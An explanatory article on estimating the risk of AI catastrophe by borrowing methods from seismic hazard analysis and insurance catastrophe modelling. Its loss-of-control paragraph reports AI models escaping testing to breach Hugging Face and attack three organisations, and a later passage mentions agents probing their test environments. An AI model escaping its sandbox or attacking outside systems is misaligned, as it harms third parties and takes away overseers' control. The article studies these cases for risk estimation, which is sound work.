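# Estimating AI catastrophe risk with methods from seismology and insurance

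## Why counting past events cannot give the risk of an AI catastrophe

Catastrophe risk estimation assigns probabilities and costs to disasters that happen too rarely to measure by counting past events. Seismologists do this for large earthquakes, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) for hurricanes, and nuclear engineers for reactor meltdowns. In the past few years, a small number of researchers, insurers and regulators have begun trying to do the same for artificial intelligence.

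*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows an engineering safety standard in defining risk as the probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity. Defining a catastrophe also requires a threshold, and there is no agreed one for AI. California's law SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). This threshold is as usable as any other, but a different one could change the number of events that count as catastrophes.

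### Rates, and what they need

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past events. A motor insurer with 100,000 policies might pay 5,000 claims in a year, at an average of $4,000 each (invented figures). The annual rate, meaning the expected number of events of a given kind per year, is then 0.05 per policy, and the expected cost is $200 per policy. Chance typically moves a count of 5,000 by about 70 either way, so the insurer knows the rate to within a percent or two. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses the same arithmetic, multiplying severity by probability by usage. Its discussion treats probability as the harder thing to estimate.

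The motor insurer can rely on this sum because claims are plentiful, one driver's crash seldom causes another's, and next year's roads will be much like last year's (statisticians call the last condition stationarity). At least the first two conditions don't hold for catastrophes. In *IAA Risk Book Catastrophe Risk*, a reference chapter for actuaries, Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025) conclude that projecting from past claims is the wrong approach for most types of catastrophe, because any one region has had too few of them.

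Insurers partly solve this problem with a catastrophe model, a simulation that splits a loss into hazard (the harmful event), exposure (the people or property in its way) and vulnerability (how much damage they suffer). An earthquake under an empty desert causes no catastrophe because nothing is exposed to it. The split is useful because evidence is much easier to find for some parts than for others. Engineers can learn how brick walls fail by studying modest earthquakes, but evidence of how often great earthquakes occur is still scarce. Clark and colleagues explain that modellers estimate such rates statistically where records are long enough, as for tropical cyclones, and otherwise use scientific studies and expert opinion, as for earthquakes and terrorist attacks.

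With a rate and a distribution of loss sizes in hand, modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation, which works out probabilities by repeated random draws. Write N for the number of events in a year and Z for the loss from each one. The year's total loss is then

L = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

If events arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, the number of events in a year, N, follows a Poisson distribution, and the total loss, L, is a compound Poisson process. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, borrows this model from the insurance literature to represent AI disasters. For each simulated year, a computer draws a value of N, draws a loss for each event, and adds up the losses. It repeats this for perhaps 10,000 years. Suppose losses reach $1 billion or more in 85 of those years. The annual exceedance probability for $1 billion, meaning the chance that a year's losses reach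 or pass that amount, is then 0.85%. American insurers pay particular attention to the losses with annual exceedance probabilities of 1% and 0.4%, known as the "1-in-100" and "1-in-250" year losses.

Running a larger simulation does not provide more evidence about how often catastrophes happen. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) describes modellers expanding a few hundred historical records into tens of thousands of simulated events. That is enough for the law of large numbers, which actuaries depend on, to apply within the model, but simulating more years only brings the average closer to what the modeller's event rate, λ, implies. For rare events, the yearly chance of a loss of at least z is roughly λ times the chance that a single event causes a loss that large. If λ is ten times too low, every probability on the loss curve is therefore about ten times too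 low, however many years are simulated.

The simulation captures aleatory uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the chance variation that remains even if the model is right. Even with λ known exactly, nobody could say whether next year will bring no events or two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model or parameter value is right. A modeller can represent it by varying λ from run to run, but deciding how widely to vary it also requires evidence. Touzet and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. They attribute this to the short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the AI models, and the training process, which fits billions of internal numbers to data without giving engineers a blueprint of the result.

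### Four years without a catastrophe

Suppose an analyst counts from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and finds no event in four years that meets the chosen definition of an AI catastrophe. Dividing zero events by four years gives a rate of zero. The same calculation would give an earthquake rate of zero for a town founded four years ago on an active fault, if no earthquake had happened there since.

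A more careful analyst asks how high the rate could be without making the clean record surprising. Under the Poisson model the chance of no events in n years is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After four years without a catastrophe (n = 4), the upper bound on the rate is 0.75 events a year, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year. Even at that rate, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in four years. Lowering the bound to 0.01 events a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.001 would take about 3,000.

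The bound is only an upper limit. To get a best estimate, many analysts use Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior distribution describing what the analyst believed beforehand. The convenient prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), which is equivalent to having already observed a events in b years. After k events in n further years, the mean estimate is (a + k)/(b + n), so after four years without an event it is a/(b + 4). Statisticians have more than one prior meant to express ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, Gamma(0.5, 0), gives a mean of 0.125 events a year. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, is Gamma(1, 0) and gives 0.25. The second estimate is twice the first, even though the data are the same, because the priors differ by half an imaginary event. For the motor insurer with 5,000 claims, that half event would make no visible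 difference.

Atwood (2014) reviewed methods for estimating failure rates of equipment that has never failed, and classes upper limits and the Jeffreys prior as pessimistic estimates. One alternative is a prior that is as vague as possible but has its mean set to an engineer's judgement. For a Poisson rate with judged mean m, that prior is Gamma(0.5, 1/(2m)). The last two rows of the table below apply it to invented judgements.

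| Prior | What the analyst assumed | Mean rate after four clean years | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 0) | All rates equally likely | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gamma(0.5, 0) | Jeffreys prior | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| Gamma(0.5, 5) | Mean of 0.1 a year | 0.056 | 0.21 |
| Gamma(0.5, 50) | Mean of 0.01 a year | 0.0093 | 0.036 |

The means differ by a factor of 27. In the bottom row, four years of observation lowered the analyst's estimate only from 0.01 to 0.0093, so it still depends almost entirely on the original judgement. The calculation also gives the data too much weight, because it treats 2023 and 2026 as equally informative about 2027 even though the models in use have changed enormously. It covers only the kinds of event that somebody thought to define.

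Atwood describes two further methods. Analysts can borrow failure data from similar equipment, which often gives more accurate results than a prior chosen to express ignorance. This requires equipment similar enough for its record to apply. Analysts can also divide a system into parts that have failure records and calculate the risk for the whole system from those records. This requires parts whose ways of failing engineers can list. Jackson and colleagues doubt that AI meets the second requirement, because general-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

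### What the record holds for different AI disasters

The term "AI catastrophe" covers many kinds of events, of which AI-assisted crime has the fullest record. The FBI's annual report on online crime included AI for the first time in its 2025 edition. It counted over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with $893 million in losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses reported in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI warned that the AI figures may be too low, and fraud victims often can't tell whether a voice or email was AI-generated.

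Reported losses can also be badly incomplete. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts more than 3,600 ransomware complaints with losses of just over $32 million, or about $9,000 each. That sum normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside repair firms, and some victims report no loss at all. The FBI calls the resulting loss rate artificially low.

Modellers most want to use these records to measure uplift, the increase in attackers' success, number or reach that comes from using AI. This requires a baseline of crime without AI, which Jackson and colleagues expect to become harder to find as criminals adopt AI in ways nobody records. Even a large set of fraud records provides little information about extreme misuse, such as an attack on a power grid. No comparable loss record exists for AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons.

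A fault in a single model can cause a different kind of disaster. Many firms now build their products on general-purpose AI models from a few companies, called foundation model providers. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure (invented figures again). If the failures are independent, about ten firms have a failure in a typical year, and the chance that all of them do is negligible. If every failure comes from one shared model, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 firms have a failure together in about one year in 100, and none do in the other years. Insurers call this accumulation risk, where one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

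Providers publish status pages and accounts of past outages, which give some evidence of how often models fail, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) judges the base rates sparse. There are even fewer records of losses that hit many customers at once. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds too little history to fit a model of how such losses cluster, and proposes using cloud outages and failures in widely shared software as stand-ins. Such stand-ins are safer for estimating the size of a loss than its frequency. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses outside loss records only to check severity, not to estimate how often AI systems fail.

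Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. No catastrophe of this kind has occurred, but there were precursors in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). To turn these episodes into a rate, an analyst would have to decide whether to count two companies or four victims, and what to divide by, perhaps the number of test runs. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from that rate is harder, because nobody knows whether one escape in ten or one in a million would go on to do catastrophic damage, and the loss record contains no case from which to work it out.

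### Who wants the numbers

Regulators want estimates even though past events cannot supply them. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lays out one voluntary way to comply. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list does not separately include the simultaneous failure of many systems built on one model, which worries insurers a good deal.

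For each risk, signatories promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to model how harm could come about and to estimate its probability and severity. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, but gives no example of a risk modelling method that would qualify. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on the subject with 22 experts and report no consensus on what the state of the art is.

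Under the European Commission's text, a company may give its risk estimate as a numerical range or as a rating such as "moderate". The decision to release a model rests mainly on capability tiers, which risk estimates may supplement, so a signatory could comply without ever stating an annual rate. Touzet and colleagues object to treating capability scores as risk estimates. A model's score on a hacking test is only one input to the expected damage, which also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how good the defences are. Still, this flexibility has some merit, because a company that reported "0.125 a year" after four years without an event would be reporting little more than its choice of the Jeffreys prior.

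The question now has legal consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's breaches, and Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, though the AI Act exempts research and lawyers dispute how far it reaches. Insurers are also under pressure, because businesses want cover for AI agents before there are enough settled claims to price it.

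Jackson and colleagues find faults in all three types of evidence available on AI. Experiments and benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but they are poor guides to how often people will use it to do harm. Selective reporting skews incident records. Expert judgement is slow and expensive to collect, prone to bias, and hard to give well without data to calibrate against. Specialists in earthquakes, hurricanes, terrorism, ice sheets and reactors have had to produce estimates from evidence with similar defects. Anyone applying one of their methods to AI needs to know where the specialists got the numbers missing from their data, how those numbers were tested, and in what ways AI would have to resemble the original subject for the method to work. Testing is especially important because a wrong estimate for an event expected once in several centuries can go unnoticed for decades.

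## Earthquakes: extrapolating from small events to large ones

Few places have had enough great earthquakes for seismologists to estimate their rate by counting them. Small earthquakes are plentiful, and there is a fairly regular relationship between the numbers of small and large ones. An analyst can therefore count the small earthquakes in an area for a few decades and calculate a rate for earthquakes larger than any recorded there.

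Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) relies on this regularity. *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (Cornell, 1968) showed how to calculate how often shaking at a site would exceed any given strength. Seismologists had often given engineers a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity, which they seldom defined. Cornell suspected they chose more cautious figures for more important projects. He thought engineers should decide how cautious to be, because they knew what a stronger structure would cost. He wanted seismologists to provide only a best estimate of how often each nearby source produced earthquakes.

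### Counting small earthquakes

An analyst begins by listing every source of earthquakes that could shake the site. Some sources are known faults. Where nobody has mapped the faults, the analyst draws a zone and assumes that earthquakes inside it follow a common pattern.

Analysts then estimate how often each source produces earthquakes. Instrumental records began around 1900 and are reliable only from about 1960, according to *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017), a fierce critique of the method. Written history goes back about 2,000 years in Italy, China and Japan, but even the Italian catalogue rarely lists more than one significant earthquake for any one seismic region. Old records can also be hard to interpret. *Earth science data for estimation of probabilistic seismic hazard and risk* (Beauval, 2025) describes a disaster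 in the Near East in January 746 that some scholars attribute to one earthquake of magnitude 7.3 to 8.0. Others think at least two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 struck 11 years and hundreds of kilometres apart, and that confusion between ancient dating systems led to their being recorded as one.

The Gutenberg-Richter law lets analysts use small earthquakes to make up for the missing large ones:

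log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or above, a reflects how active the region is, and b is how steeply the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Most studies find b close to 1, so each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. An Italian catalogue that starts in 1981 has a b of 0.99, and only 19 of its 20,547 earthquakes reached magnitude 5.5.

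In a hypothetical region with a = 4 and b = 1, earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above occur 10^(4−5) = 0.1 times a year, and those of magnitude 7 and above occur 10^(4−7) = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. If b were 0.8 and the magnitude-5 rate stayed the same, the magnitude-7 rate would be 0.1 × 10^(−0.8×2) ≈ 0.0025 a year, or once in 400 years. Lowering b from 1 to 0.8 therefore makes magnitude-7 earthquakes 2.5 times as frequent and magnitude-8 earthquakes four times as frequent.

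An analyst with records only of earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above might need centuries to learn which slope is right, but records of smaller earthquakes would show it much sooner. The region has about 10 earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 and above if b = 1, and about 4 if b = 0.8. A decade of monitoring would therefore record about 100 or about 40, and chance typically moves those counts by only 10 or 6. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of b is b divided by the square root of the number of earthquakes in the sample, so 100 earthquakes are enough to estimate b to within about 10%.

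All this assumes that the line stays straight, but it has to bend at some magnitude. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy but only a tenfold drop in frequency, so the total energy would be infinite if the line never bent. Mulargia and colleagues reproduce a worldwide analysis for 1977–2000 in which the line fits up to about magnitude 7.7. Above that, earthquakes are rarer than the line predicts, and the gap grows with magnitude.

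Analysts usually handle the bend by choosing a maximum magnitude for each source. This choice can greatly affect estimates of rare, violent shaking, and it is very hard to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2024 *Evaluation of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) for Nuclear Installations* describes an attempt to test maximum magnitudes in Japan and Switzerland. In north-western Switzerland, a reasonably reliable test would need more than 3,000 years of records. The researchers concluded that the maximum magnitude is in practice a free parameter.

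Geologists can also measure how fast a fault is moving. In Ecuador, Beauval's team multiplied the stiffness of the rock by each fault's area and yearly slip to get a yearly budget of seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size. Once the team assumes a slope and a maximum magnitude, this budget determines a. For the Chingual fault, the geological estimate of slip, 9.8 mm a year, agrees well with the geodetic estimate of 8.1 mm. Nobody knows how much of the movement happens without earthquakes, so the team ran one version of the model assuming none does and another assuming 50% does.

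### From earthquakes to shaking at one site

Engineers design for the shaking at a particular place. They estimate it with a ground-motion model, which gives the probability of each strength of shaking for an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance. The model gives probabilities because two earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance can shake a site quite differently. Analysts often borrow these models. Ecuador has had a network of about 80 instruments for some 15 years but still has no model of its own, so Beauval's team used several that other researchers had fitted to global, Chilean, Japanese and other data.

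The hazard integral combines sources, rates and ground motion:

λ(A > x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(A > x | m, r) fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r) dm dr

The left side is the yearly rate at which shaking A at the site exceeds a level x. On the right, νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes on source i above some minimum magnitude, fᵢ(m) is the distribution of their magnitudes, usually taken from the Gutenberg-Richter law, and gᵢ(r) is the distribution of their distances from the site. The ground-motion model gives P(A > x | m, r), the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r produces shaking above x.

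The analyst multiplies the rate of each possible earthquake by the chance that it shakes the site hard enough, then adds up the results. Beauval's examples for Quito include a magnitude 8.2 earthquake on the boundary between two plates, about once in 800 years, and a magnitude 6.0 earthquake on the fault at Quito itself, about once in 600 years.

The table below applies this to the invented region, for shaking above 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity). The chances in the second column are also invented.

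| Magnitude | Chance of shaking above 0.2g | Yearly rate, b = 1 | Contribution, b = 1 | Yearly rate, b = 0.8 | Contribution, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 1% | 0.090 | 0.00090 | 0.084 | 0.00084 |
| 6 to 7 | 10% | 0.009 | 0.00090 | 0.013 | 0.00133 |
| 7 and above | 50% | 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.0025 | 0.00126 |
| Total | | | 0.0023 | | 0.0034 |

With b = 1, shaking at the site exceeds 0.2g about once in 435 years, and with b = 0.8, about once in 290. The lower value makes magnitude-7 earthquakes 2.5 times as frequent but raises the hazard by only half, because moderate earthquakes contribute much of the hazard. The choice of b would matter more for stronger shaking, which only large earthquakes are likely to cause.

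The analyst repeats the sum for many levels of shaking to get a hazard curve, which engineers use to find the level they must design for. Building codes often use the level with a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years. Under the Poisson model, shaking with a return period of T years has a 1 − e^(−50/T) chance of occurring at least once in 50 years, so a 10% chance corresponds to T ≈ 475 years. Such shaking does not come at regular intervals, though the term "return period" can suggest otherwise. Beauval points out that among 100 separate 475-year periods, about 37 would have no such shaking, 37 would have it once, and the rest would have it more than once. Nuclear engineers design for much rarer shaking, commonly with a return period of 10,000 years or more.

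### Logic trees and the Swiss reactors

In a quiet region, the catalogue may contain too few earthquakes to show whether b is 1 or 0.8. Analysts handle this epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree, in which each branch is a plausible model or parameter value with a weight. They calculate a hazard curve for every path through the tree, of which there can be thousands, and report the weighted mean and the spread. For example, suppose magnitude-7 earthquakes occur at a rate of 0.001 a year if b = 1 and 0.0025 a year if b = 0.8. If an expert gives these values weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean rate is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.0016 a year, or about once in 620 years.

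The weights often come from experts who disagree. In 1997 a group of American specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), published a four-level procedure for organising these experts. At Level 4, the most elaborate, a facilitator leads a panel of experts who study the same data and hear scientists argue for rival models. The experts then assign weights, defend them to one another and revise them. Reviewers follow the work from the start. The experts are supposed to represent the range of views that informed specialists could defend, and to put aside attachment to their own theories. Some ice-sheet researchers have scored their experts on questions with known answers, but the SSHAC procedure does not include this step.

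The PEGASOS study applied this procedure to the sites of Switzerland's four nuclear power plants. The plants' association, swissnuclear, paid for it, and Nagra, the national cooperative for radioactive waste, managed it. ENSI (2016), a review by the Swiss nuclear regulator, confirms that the project followed SSHAC Level 4 and finished in 2004. Separate panels worked on earthquake sources, ground motion and the effect of the soil beneath each plant. For the plant at Beznau, Nagra's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites (PEGASOS Project)* (2004) gives separate results for rock, for soil at the surface, and for soil at depths of 6 and 15 metres. Scherbaum, one of the experts, recalls in *Fundamental Concepts of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that some of the method's concepts were new and partly counterintuitive to him when he joined the project.

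In *PEGASOS*, the regulator ENSI gives the project a mainly positive assessment. ENSI used the results to improve the plants' earthquake safety, but it also wanted refinements that might reduce their "substantial spread". According to Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, quantifying uncertainty had been the project's key aspect, so in one sense the utilities had paid to have that spread measured. They nevertheless commissioned a second study, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, which finished in 2013.

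The most persistent critic was Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant. *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* (Klügel, 2016) notes that the earth scientists worked completely independently of the companies paying them. In 2005 Klügel had published a series of papers arguing that SSHAC's way of combining expert opinions had inflated the hazard. Budnitz, Cornell and Morris, all former members of the SSHAC committee, published a reply that year. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since higher hazard estimates can mean expensive work for a plant and the committee had designed the procedure. The argument was hard to settle with data because Switzerland has few strong earthquakes.

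*Methods for evaluating the significance and importance of differences*, by Douglas, Crowley and colleagues, compares five studies of Beznau, including PEGASOS and its refinement. The mean estimates of 475-year shaking range from about 0.04g to 0.10g. Estimates of how often a given level of shaking occurs can differ even more. At about 0.06g, the yearly frequency changed by about 250% between PEGASOS and its refinement. Under one published rule of thumb, changes below 25% are too small to matter, given how precisely such hazards can be estimated. By that standard the two studies clearly disagree, although they covered the same site with the same formal procedure within a decade. By another test, which compares the overall distributions of shaking, the change is small.

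In 2016 the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, set new hazard assumptions by ordinance and called on the operators to produce new safety cases. A formal procedure had made the disagreement visible and traceable, but the regulator still had to use its legal authority to choose which hazard values to adopt.

### Testing the maps

The best-known failure of a hazard map is its failure to anticipate the Tohoku earthquake in Japan. Stein and Friedrich (2014) explain that the mapmakers divided the trench off the coast into segments about 150 km long and used the historical record to infer how large an earthquake each could produce. The mapmakers put the chance of severe shaking off Tohoku in the next 30 years below 0.1%, which implies a return period of at least 30,000 years. Within two years, on 11 March 2011, five segments broke together in an earthquake of about magnitude 9, while official forecasts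 had assumed a maximum of 8.

Stein and Friedrich list other surprises. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti both occurred on faults that mapmakers had rated as low hazard. The 2011 shaking in Christchurch, New Zealand, was much stronger than the level forecast for the next 10,000 years.

These cases could mean that the maps are bad or only that the mapmakers were unlucky. If a map covers 1,000 independent places, shaking should exceed the 475-year level at about two of them each year, and looking only at those two would make even an accurate map seem useless. But luck is a less convincing explanation where the supposed return period was 10,000 or 30,000 years. Stein and Friedrich also observe that mapmakers redraw their maps after a surprise, whereas a lottery does not change its odds because somebody wins. Italian mapmakers revised their 1999 map after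 it missed an earthquake in 2002, and the 2006 map then missed one in 2012. Arthur Frankel of the US Geological Survey published a critical comment in 2013 on a paper about why such maps fail.

Mulargia and colleagues want to abandon PSHA because of the failed maps and because they object to its assumptions. The usual Poisson model treats earthquakes as independent, but real ones cluster, so analysts delete aftershocks from the catalogue before fitting the model, even though aftershocks can destroy buildings. The critics' deeper objection is that a frequency in a past record is a probability only if a random process with stable properties produced the record, and they think nobody has shown that earthquakes come from such a process. They also regard logic trees as a way of averaging ignorance, and contrast the use of expert opinion in PSHA with Newton's law of gravitation, which can be applied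 without it.

Mulargia and colleagues quote the seismologist Roger Musson, who defended the method in 2012 by writing that analysts had successfully applied it in countless studies. They reply that this seems to count a study as a success if the client or regulator accepted it. Musson also argued that checking the yearly chance of 0.2g shaking directly might take 100,000 years of observation, and that simulating those years from a model of the earthquakes is the next best thing. They call this circular, because the simulation assumes the random process whose existence is in question. They are right that a simulation can't validate its own inputs. However, their proposal to stop calculating probabilities leaves an engineer with no way to compare a 500-year hazard with a 50,000-year one. Stein and Friedrich describe a middle position, common in recent discussions, that the procedure is reasonable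 but some of its inputs are poorly known or unknowable. The Tohoku forecast fits that description well, because it depended on a maximum magnitude that the record was too short to support.

Forecasts can be tested against later earthquakes, but a site's own record is usually too short. Beauval considers a model that gives a rate of 0.1 a year when the true rate is 0.2. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this twofold error about one time in seven with ten years of data, and about five times in six with a century of data.

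Researchers therefore pool records from many sites to make up for the short record at each one. The IAEA describes an Italian comparison in which nearly all the hazard models were compatible with data from 76 stations, each with at least 25 years of records. Pooling helps less than it would if the stations were independent, because one earthquake shakes many of them at once. Researchers also look for fragile stalagmites that are still standing, since these set a limit on how strongly the ground has shaken over thousands of years.

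Some tests have been more decisive, such as one in California in which researchers registered forecasts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above, then waited five years to test them. The three best models used only the record of past earthquakes, and one did well enough that the state's forecasters included it in their next official model. Two official models passed the five-year tests but underestimated the number of earthquakes when researchers checked them against the previous 40 years.

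An Italian study shows that a formula can fit common, moderate shaking well and still be wrong about rare, severe shaking. The study tested a formula for how intensity fades with distance against more than 50,000 historical reports. The formula implied 6,772 observations at intensity VII (moderate effects) or above, close to the 6,804 in the record. At intensity X (very severe effects) or above, it implied 292, about four times the 68 in the record.

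Because the tests are so weak, the IAEA prefers to lower the weight of a branch that fits the observations poorly rather than reject the model outright. In the Bayesian version, a branch's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. The weights must add up to one, so if every branch is wrong, the least bad can still end up with most of the weight.

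### Looking for a similar law in AI incidents

To extrapolate from small AI incidents to catastrophes, an analyst would need a scale for their size, a record that is complete above some size, and a stable relation between size and frequency. Nobody appears to have established such a relation for AI incidents in general. The FBI's 2025 totals for complaints mentioning AI give an average loss of about $40,000 per complaint, but an average doesn't show how quickly incidents become rarer as their size increases. Seismologists estimate the smallest magnitude that a network reliably detected in each period and exclude smaller earthquakes when they fit the relation between size and frequency. AI incident records have no comparable threshold, partly because companies may not disclose failures.

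Suppose better records showed 1,000 AI-assisted frauds a year with losses above $100,000 (an invented figure), and that the number fell tenfold for each tenfold increase in loss, which is a slope of 1. Extrapolating to losses above $1 billion would give one such fraud every ten years. A slope of 0.8 would give one every 19 months, and a slope of 1.2 would give one every 63 years. The last two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 because the extrapolation covers four powers of ten, which magnifies a modest error in the slope.

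A more basic question is whether small and large incidents have the same cause. There is a good case that they do for earthquakes. Stein and Friedrich think that every earthquake probably starts as a tiny one and that only a few grow into larger ones. But some seismologists believe that particular faults repeatedly produce "characteristic" earthquakes of roughly the same size, in which case we could learn much less about large earthquakes from small ones. Mulargia and colleagues reject this idea and cite tests on subduction zones around the world in which it did no better than chance.

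Most AI incidents are not small versions of the catastrophes that people worry about. A voice-cloning fraud does not grow into a biological attack, because the attack needs different people, materials and skills. Extrapolation is more plausible within a narrow class of incidents. Short and long outages at one AI provider may have the same causes, and so may minor and serious escapes by AI agents from test environments. If companies shared their records, an analyst could fit a separate line relating size to frequency for each class.

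Unlike faults, people react to small incidents. A developer that catches an agent probing its test environment for weaknesses can fix them, so a year with many minor incidents might be followed by fewer serious ones. Conversely, as models become more reliable, minor errors may become rarer while users trust the models with larger tasks. An analyst extrapolating from the number of incidents would then conclude that the risk was falling, even though the worst possible error had become more severe.

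The Tohoku forecast treated each segment of the trench separately, which ruled out an earthquake that broke five at once. An analyst who sets a maximum loss for each company using AI, without checking which of them depend on the same model, would make the same mistake.

### Rates that change within months

Earthquake analysts can assume a constant rate because the plates move steadily over millions of years, but even for them the assumption is doubtful. Mulargia and colleagues argue that the rate might look nearly constant in a catalogue 100,000 years long, but probably doesn't in the short ones available. In North China, large earthquakes moved between fault systems over 2,000 years without breaking the same segment twice. Stein and Friedrich distinguish shallow uncertainty, where the past gives usable odds, from deep uncertainty, where it does not. They compare shallow uncertainty to estimating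 whether a footballer will score a penalty, and deep uncertainty to predicting next season's champions.

AI capabilities change within months, and if the rate of catastrophes changes too, old records quickly become less informative. Four years without a catastrophe gave an upper bound of 0.75 events a year, assuming a constant rate. If the rate instead doubles every year and is λ this year, the four years together contribute λ(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛) = 1.875λ expected events, and the upper bound for this year rises to 1.6. A longer record would barely lower it. However many earlier years the analyst adds, the sum stays below 2λ, the number of events expected in two years at the present rate, so the bound stays above 1.5.

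One reply is that analysts should condition the rate on capability, and let only the mix of models change over time:

λ(t) = Σ_c u_c(t) × r_c

Here u_c(t) is the amount of use in year t of models at capability level c, and r_c is the number of incidents per unit of use at that level. The overall rate can rise rapidly while each r_c stays constant. This addresses part of the problem well because it separates growth in use from growth in danger, although use is hard to measure. Seismologists similarly apply one ground-motion model to regions with very different earthquake rates.

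This approach works less well for the models that matter most. Suppose three successive generations caused 10, 20 and 40 minor incidents per million tasks (invented figures). An analyst might project 80 for the next. If none of the three has caused a catastrophe, the analyst must also extrapolate from minor incidents to catastrophic ones, for a model that nobody has used. Capability also has several dimensions, unlike earthquake magnitude, so a new model might improve slightly on general tests and greatly at hacking. r_c can also change while the model stays the same, as attackers learn to use it or defenders learn to stop them.

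Part of this can be tested. Seismologists trust the Gutenberg-Richter law largely because b stays close to 1 in so many places, and Mulargia and colleagues note that reported variations in it have often turned out to be doubtful. AI developers could check whether the slope for one narrow class of incident stays the same from one generation of models to the next. By the rule of thumb for b, estimating each slope to within 10% would take about 100 comparable incidents per generation, and a 10% error would still change a projection across four powers of ten by a factor of 2.5. Developers could also register forecasts in advance, as the California researchers did, and count the incidents after each release. If the slope stayed the same through several generations, that would be some reason to extrapolate to the next, at least for incidents somewhat larger than those already on record.

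## Hurricanes: how reinsurers turn simulated disasters into a loss curve

A seismic hazard curve gives the chance of strong shaking at one site. An insurer with policies on thousands of buildings also needs to know the chance that a single event will damage many of them at once, and what that would cost. Catastrophe models estimate both, but most insurers took little notice of them until a hurricane hit Florida in 1992.

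### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew came ashore near Homestead, south of Miami, on 24 August 1992. Within hours, a five-year-old company called Applied Insurance Research (AIR) estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. The final total was $15.5 billion, according to Churney and Ma (2012), an anniversary account published by AIR.

Few people in the industry had expected anything close. Insurers had thought a hurricane anywhere on the coast could cost the whole market at most $7 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). In Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022), AIR's founder, Karen Clark, remembers a client betting her five pounds that Andrew would cost no more than $6 billion. In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, she admits that she didn't fully believe the model's numbers either.

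These low expectations came from relying on past claims. Churney and Ma write that underwriters once stuck pins in maps to avoid insuring too many buildings in one place. Most had given this up by the 1960s and 1970s, and many companies judged their potential losses from their own limited claims. Meanwhile, population density on the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990. The last big storm, Hurricane Hugo in 1989, was also misleading. It was a Category 4, but its strongest winds crossed a thinly populated part of South Carolina, and it cost insurers only $4 billion.

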